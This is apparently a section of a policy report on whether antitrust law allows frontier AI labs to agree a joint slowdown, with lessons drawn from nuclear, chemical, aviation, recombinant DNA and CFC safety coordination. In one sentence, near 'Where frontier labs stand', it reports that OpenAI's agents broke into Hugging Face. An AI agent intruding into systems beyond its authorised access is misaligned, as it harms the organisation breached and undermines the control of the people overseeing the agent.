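Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union restricts agreements between companies, expressly including those that limit "technical development", so it would probably cover a joint slowdown. Unlike companies facing the American per se rule, labs could still try to justify the agreement. They would have to show that it promoted technical or economic progress, gave consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricted competition no more than necessary and left enough competition in place. An agreement among all the leading labs would have the most trouble meeting the last condition.

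A 2023 EU regulation exempts some joint research between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25 per cent. The exemption does not apply if they agree to limit output. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be $6.8 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate of revenue. An American exemption would not protect the labs from such a fine if their agreement affected European customers.

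### Felstead's remedies

The quickest remedy would be new guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. Their 2000 guidelines described collaborations that they would normally not challenge, including joint research if at least three independent research efforts remained outside it. With five frontier labs, two could have worked together on safety because three others would have remained. But the guidelines did not protect agreements that were illegal per se, so they would not have covered an agreement to pause.

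The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comment on replacing them. A former FTC general counsel welcomed the inquiry in a submission published by the Mercatus Center. In new guidelines, the agencies could explain how they would judge a temporary pause triggered by a dangerous test result, but the guidelines would not bind private plaintiffs.

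A lab can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it will not state its intentions. It can change its position even after sending a favourable letter. Felstead knew of no such request from the labs in 2025 and thought they might fear an inconclusive answer that drew attention to them.

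Congress could go further by expanding the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and testing. Companies that notify the government of their project also owe only actual damages if they lose, so the $3 billion in the earlier example would fall to $1 billion. The law excludes agreements that restrict output, but Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that respond to specific dangers and are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

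Another possibility is a full exemption from competition law for sharing safety information, modelled on a 2015 law about cybersecurity threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted one that covers "information or assistance" for preventing, investigating or reducing risks from frontier models, and Felstead supports the idea. The exemption would make warnings and joint testing legally safer, but its wording probably would not cover a promise to stop training.

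The president may already be able to authorise more coordination between labs. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act provides a defence against antitrust claims for companies that carry out certain voluntary agreements made with the government for national defence. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Informal encouragement from officials is not enough, since the Supreme Court rejected that argument from oil companies in 1940. Labs that agreed to limit their pace because officials had privately asked them to could therefore still face antitrust liability.

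### The dispute over an exemption

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC Chair Ferguson said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both an exemption and new regulations. Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson thought the companies were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

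Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and argue that safety talks can go ahead in the meantime under a suitable structure. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks existing law gives labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. ProMarket warns that a coalition for cyber defence could become a front for an illegal cartel, and recommends business review letters as a safeguard.

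The suspicion has an economic basis. OpenAI spent more on research and development in 2025 than it earned in revenue. If every lab paused research, each could cut its largest costs without losing customers to a better model. Similarly, Gan's labs accept a common rule because it does not change their chances of winning the prize. A slowdown could therefore appeal even to labs that cared nothing about safety.

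But a slowdown among incumbents alone gives newcomers time to catch up. It protects the incumbents mainly if regulation also holds the newcomers back, the combination Ferguson criticised. Congress could reduce this danger by exempting only agreements on specified safety tests, with an expiry date and no discussion of prices or customers. Felstead also opposes a general exemption.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of unnamed antitrust experts about this question. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. Some thought courts could already tell genuine safety cooperation from a cartel. One disagreed, arguing that the engineers' case may prevent courts from weighing safety against a loss of competition. If that expert is right, labs can hold safety talks without an exemption, as Hanley and Rao argue, but cannot count on existing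 law to protect an agreement on pace.

### How far the law explains what labs have not done

Antitrust law seems to be more an excuse for not sharing findings, testing jointly or setting common standards than a barrier to doing so. Labs have done all three without an exemption, including through the Frontier Model Forum. They have also cooperated to protect their business. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* reported that the Justice Department's antitrust chief said only that his department monitored such matters and that he was open to "creative solutions".

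Competition law is a barrier to an agreement on pace. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that, within two weeks of Amodei's essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI unit and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI at the expense of paying subscribers. No such agreement is public, and statements in favour of slowing down do not prove that one exists. Still, the case shows that labs can be sued over a slowdown even if the government takes no action.

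Federal officials have sent mixed signals. In March a White House adviser, Ryan Baasch, urged antitrust enforcers to be wary of intervening in AI because at least five frontier labs were constantly overtaking each other, which he called "a blessing" (Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026)). A joint slowdown would weaken that rivalry. Some senators were more receptive. Earlier in the year they had sought a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026)).

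Competition law does not explain why a lab fails to slow down alone, and it does not stop labs from campaigning together for a binding limit. Since 1961 the US Supreme Court has protected competitors who jointly lobby for legislation, even if it would reduce competition. Amodei (2026) took this route in November, proposing legislation that would include speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Such a law would remove most of the American antitrust risk. It could also bind labs that did not want to slow down, whereas an antitrust exemption would only allow willing labs to agree to do so.

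## Rivals in other fields that coordinated on safety

Rivals in several older fields have coordinated on safety, some under a law and some without one. American nuclear operators, chemical companies and airlines agreed on safer ways to run their plants and aircraft. Biologists working on recombinant DNA accepted limits on their research, and makers of the refrigerant gases called CFCs accepted limits on their product. These two cases are more similar to an agreement on the pace of AI development.

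### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident hurt even utilities that had nothing to do with it. Electric utilities' shares fell as a group, and Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, noted that regulators had not approved a new American nuclear plant since. The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose first chairman concluded that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Joseph Rees's history of nuclear safety after the accident, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this idea.

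Companies share a fate in this sense when an accident at one harms the others, usually because the public and regulators cannot tell a careful company from a careless one. Each has a reason to care how its rivals behave, but that alone does not make any of them careful. Suppose five companies could each take precautions that cost $3 million a year. Without them, a company's accidents cost it $2 million a year on average and each of its four rivals $1 million. A company that acts alone pays $3 million to save $2 million. If all five take the precautions, each pays $3 million and avoids $6 million in losses, yet each could still gain $1 million by quietly skipping its own. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the shared damage gives the companies a reason to want a common rule, but they still need a way to enforce it.

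James Ellis, a former head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), credits its success partly to an ultimatum that made membership mandatory. INPO regularly evaluates each plant against standards above the government's minimum, according to *NRC's Relationship With INPO*, a 1991 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Once a year, the utilities' chief executives meet privately and see the plants ranked from best to worst (Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*). The chairman of one utility said he always knew what was going on at its nuclear station but knew less about its other plants (Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010).

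A plant's score also affects what it pays the industry's joint insurer, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down, or to delay starting them, until they had fixed specific problems. INPO can also pass its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. INPO had done this twice by the time of King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

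Rees, who drew on more than 100 interviews, judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the whole industry joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the government also tightened its own oversight after the accident.

These companies also had little to lose by cooperating. Ellis points out that utilities served separate regions and used essentially the same technology. A utility lost no customers by teaching another how to run a reactor. The group was also small, with 27 members according to NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

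### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King measured how the disaster changed the links between chemical companies by tracking the share prices of other companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 smaller accidents from 1980 to 2000.

| Period | Loss in share price at other companies in the same line of business after an average accident |
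|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | 0.3% |
| After Bhopal, before the industry's safety programme | 1.1% |
| After the programme began | Negligible |

Over the whole period, a company lost about 1.4 per cent after an average accident of its own. So in the years after Bhopal, an accident hurt a company's rivals almost as much as it hurt the company itself.

The chemical industry's trade association launched its safety programme, Responsible Care, in 1989. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices but set their own pollution targets. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association expelled nobody for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox attribute this partly to competition law, which often restricts how far rivals can punish each other for breaking a collective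 agreement.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using official pollution records for 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and judged each plant against others of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. In one analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. In another, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half in those years, so members could cite real progress even though non-members had done at least as well.

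This comparison could be unfair to the programme if companies that found it hard to cut pollution joined to get help. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) addressed this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* by looking at the other plants a company owned. For example, if local pressure on a plant in New Jersey makes a company join, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to that plant's own pollution. With this correction, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. In an earlier version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had found no average change in pollution relative to a plant's workforce. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but they found no benefit in either version.

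*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership did reduce accidents, by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69 per cent. A second method put the reduction at only 0.66 per 100 plants. The campaign group PIRG counted more than 25,000 accidents at members' plants from 1990 to 2003 and saw no decline (*Irresponsible Care*), but it did not compare them with other plants. Members may have worked harder on accidents than on pollution because an explosion makes the news and damages the whole industry, while routine emissions rarely do.

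Barnett and King found that after 1989 an accident at a member company did less damage to other companies' share prices, whether or not those companies were members. They attribute this to plant tours, public outreach and a better emergency response, which reassured people. If they are right, an industry body can remove the losses that one company's accident causes its rivals without removing the danger, and its members then have less reason to watch each other.

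From 2005 the association required outside auditors to certify every member. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants either.

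The auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing safety and pollution, but did not require it to keep pollution below any set level, according to a 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues. The audits may also have come too late to add much, because by 2002 government rules covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

### Airlines after two crashes in 1996

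Airlines compete for passengers on fares, routes and service, but a crash can make people afraid to fly with any of them. In 1996, the crashes of ValuJet flight 592 and TWA flight 800 in the United States killed 340 people. In February 1997, a White House commission told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80 percent within a decade. Airlines and the government then formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) and adopted the same goal, according to the timeline in ASIAS's *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing*.

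CAST studies accident data to find the most common causes and agrees on remedies. Airlines adopt these voluntarily, but FAA inspectors follow up with each airline. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 per cent from 1998 to 2008, or about 16 per cent a year. The FAA gives part of the credit to new aircraft and new regulations. Nobody can separate their effects from CAST's with much confidence, because no comparable group of American airlines was outside the programme. Fatal crashes are also so rare that a few can change the figure greatly.

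In 2007 the FAA and the industry added ASIAS, a system for pooling safety data. MITRE, which analyses the data, describes it as building on CAST's success. ASIAS removes the airlines' names and combines their records, so an airline can compare itself with the industry without learning which rival had which problem (NBAA's *Safety data sharing*). Even so, some operators feared that someone would misuse their data, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, which counted 45 member airlines at the time. Pooled data can explain little of the 83 per cent fall, since the pooling began only a year before the period ended.

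Like the nuclear operators, the airlines gave up little by cooperating. CAST did not ask them to fly less. A better checklist or cockpit warning does not reveal an airline's plans, and it costs every carrier about the same.

### Biologists who paused their own research

Scientists compete to publish discoveries first. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared they might create a dangerous microbe. Yi (2025) traces the early experiments to two graduate students in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, who abandoned some of their planned work.

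In July 1974 Berg and other prominent scientists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess the danger. The moratorium covered the work that seemed riskiest, such as splicing genes from animal tumour viruses or making bacteria more toxic or more drug-resistant, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

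Nobody inspected laboratories to check that they were following the ban. Competition may have helped, because scientists get credit for an experiment only by publishing it, and publication would have exposed the breach. Someone could still have worked in secret and published after the ban ended, but the temptation was limited because most research on the technique could continue and the ban lasted only about seven months.

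The pause ended with a meeting of about 150 scientists at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed almost unanimously that every experiment should include physical and biological barriers suited to its risk. Work then resumed under those conditions, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned them into rules for the research it funded.

It is unknown whether the pause prevented any harm, because nobody ran the experiments without precautions for comparison. An encyclopedia entry, *Asilomar Conference*, records that some critics thought the organisers had alarmed the public for nothing or were promoting themselves, while others saw successful self-regulation. The case does show that competitors can stop risky work before an accident. But there was hardly any business to lose in 1974, two years before the founding of Genentech, the first company built on the technique.

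### DuPont and the ban on CFCs

CFCs cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. DuPont, the largest maker, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but argued against regulation in the meantime.

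American consumer companies began to remove CFCs from aerosols and the US government then banned most such uses, but European governments declined to follow. As a result, DuPont and other American CFC makers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market. DuPont's scientists had identified possible substitutes, but these were too toxic or too expensive, and customers would not pay more while CFCs were still available. In the early 1980s the company stopped funding research on substitutes.

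In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Industry officials came to expect strict American rules, which could have put DuPont at a disadvantage again. In 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits, and European makers suspected that it had made a secret breakthrough in substitutes. DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which required countries to halve CFC production by 2000, only after American officials had assured it that European rivals would gain no advantage from the treaty.

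In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The decision kept a promise the company had made 13 years earlier, and it came at a time when stopping suited its business.

The old product was barely profitable by then. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. At eight times the price, a company could sell a quarter of the old volume and still double its revenue. Buyers would accept the increase because the gas was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. But only a ban on the cheaper product could create this market. A DuPont manager said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

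DuPont's plan did not fully succeed. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, and Congress taxed the extra profits on the remaining CFCs and later restricted some of the substitutes. Even so, the substitutes eventually earned more than CFCs had, according to CNN Money's *The ozone lesson* (2007).

Compliance was relatively easy to check because the industry already had a reliable system for reporting production, and scientists could measure CFCs in the air. Developing countries, whose use was growing fast, would not take part without money and access to the new technology, and in 1990 the richer countries agreed to set up a fund. The treaty has since ended 99 per cent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).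 This is the largest measured change in any of the five cases, and the only one that came from a binding international limit.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Shared damage from one firm's accident | Visible compliance | Outside enforcement | Number of parties | Cost of restraint to competitive position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | High | High inside the industry, low to the public | Strong: regulator and insurer | 27 | Low |
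| Chemical companies | High after Bhopal | Low, even after audits began | Weak within the programme | 130 to 160 members in the 1990s | Moderate |
| Airlines | High | High to the regulator | Strong: FAA inspectors | 45 in the data pool | Low |
| Biologists | Feared, but no accident had happened | Moderate, through publication | None during the pause | Many laboratories | Moderate but brief |
| CFC makers | High, though from normal use and not accidents | High | Strong: treaty and national laws | Fewer than six large makers | High alone, low under a common rule |

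In every case, the rivals had suffered shared damage or feared it, which can help explain why they began to coordinate but not why some achieved more than others. Outside enforcement fits the results better. The nuclear operators, airlines and CFC makers had government backing, and safety improved greatly in all three fields. Responsible Care had no such backing, and its members did no better on pollution than companies outside it. The biologists coordinated without enforcement, but only for seven months. Andrew King, who worked on both early chemical studies, likewise concludes that effective programmes need an outside threat and an impartial check on compliance (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

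Enforcement seems to help rivals coordinate more than being few in number does. Dozens of airlines cooperated under a strong regulator, while the few large CFC makers resisted limits for a decade.

### Where frontier labs stand

An accident at one frontier lab does some damage to the others. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei called for every lab to slow down, and politicians took more interest in regulating all of them. But a lab can also gain from a rival's trouble, as Anthropic did when some users left ChatGPT over OpenAI's military contract. Evidence from carmakers suggests that the shared harm can be larger than the gain. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more of its market value than the company issuing the recall, according to research that Barnett and King cite. Once more labs have publicly traded shares, economists could repeat Barnett and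 King's test on them. Google's and Meta's share prices would probably move least, because most of their income comes from other businesses.

A catastrophe of the kind the race models describe would harm every lab far more than damage to their shared reputation would. But labs may respond mainly to the threat they notice first. King and Lenox warn that companies worried about a shared reputation can protect it by improving public opinion instead of their own conduct.

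Compliance is harder to see at AI labs than at nuclear plants or CFC factories. Nuclear operators can open their plants to each other because they have few secrets worth stealing, while an unreleased model may be a lab's most valuable secret. The METR staff who work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI are the closest equivalent to INPO's inspectors. The airlines' method of removing names from pooled data would work less well for the labs, because there are only five of them and a rival could often guess where an incident had happened. Labs also cannot rely on publication to expose cheating, as the biologists could, because a lab can profit from a discovery it keeps secret.

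The labs face outside enforcement more like the chemical companies' than the nuclear operators', because state laws impose only small fines and the White House accord sets no penalties. Responsible Care's auditors checked arrangements much like those the accord requires, and neither emissions nor accidents measurably changed. The accord's auditors would be more likely to make a difference if they measured what the models do and how much compute goes to each use.

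The small number of frontier labs helps, because five companies can negotiate more easily than 150. There were also about five large CFC makers. But Chinese developers are only months behind, and an agreement would have to deal with them much as the CFC agreement had to deal with developing countries, which were a growing part of the problem. Those countries joined in return for money and a promise of easier access to technology. The labs could hardly make the same offer, because sharing their technology would help the followers catch up in the race that a safety agreement would be meant to slow.

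Frontier labs would lose more of their competitive position by showing restraint than the rivals in most of these cases did. A utility that shut a reactor for repairs kept its customers, and an airline that adopted a new checklist kept flying. A lab that slows down alone can fall behind its rivals, as DuPont did in the late 1970s when American makers gave up aerosols and European makers did not.

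DuPont escaped that position because it had a more profitable product to sell once the old one became illegal. A lab that agreed to slow down would have only its existing models to sell, plus whatever safer ones it could build within the limit. Some labs might still gain from a rule that burdened their rivals more than it burdened them. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for companies that would gain in this way, because environmental groups and DuPont achieved together what neither had achieved alone. A lab's commercial motive therefore justifies checking the details of its proposal rather than rejecting it.

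Maxwell and Briscoe also warn against treating the ozone treaty as a model for climate policy. The large CFC makers stood to profit from the ban, and the ban's costs were spread thinly among users, whereas the costs of preventing climate change would fall heavily on a few industries. A slowdown in AI is more like climate policy, because a few companies would bear much of the cost and everyone would benefit.

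### How much five cases can prove

Five cases are too few to tell which of five features matters most, especially when the features tend to occur together. The nuclear operators had strong enforcement, few members and little competition, so any of these could explain their success.

These cases are also famous partly because they produced results. If companies in 20 industries feared shared damage and tried to coordinate, but only 3 industries succeeded, a history covering just those 3 would make shared damage look like a reliable cause of cooperation despite the 17 failures. Failed talks leave no institute or treaty, and often no records. Other companies reach agreements but keep them secret, as carmakers did when they agreed to hold back pollution controls. Jennifer Nash notes another form of selection, in that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that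 the public distrusts or considers dangerous.

Responsible Care is the only case in which researchers could compare many participants with many non-participants over several years, and it is also the least impressive. The falls in risk at nuclear plants and airlines might look smaller if similar comparisons were possible there, so the available evidence probably overstates those successes.

Most of these efforts also began after people had died or the damage had become visible, and they were slow. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, and the chemical industry did not require outside audits until 21 years after Bhopal. Amodei's warning about misaligned AI agents, by contrast, concerned only the next 6 to 12 months.
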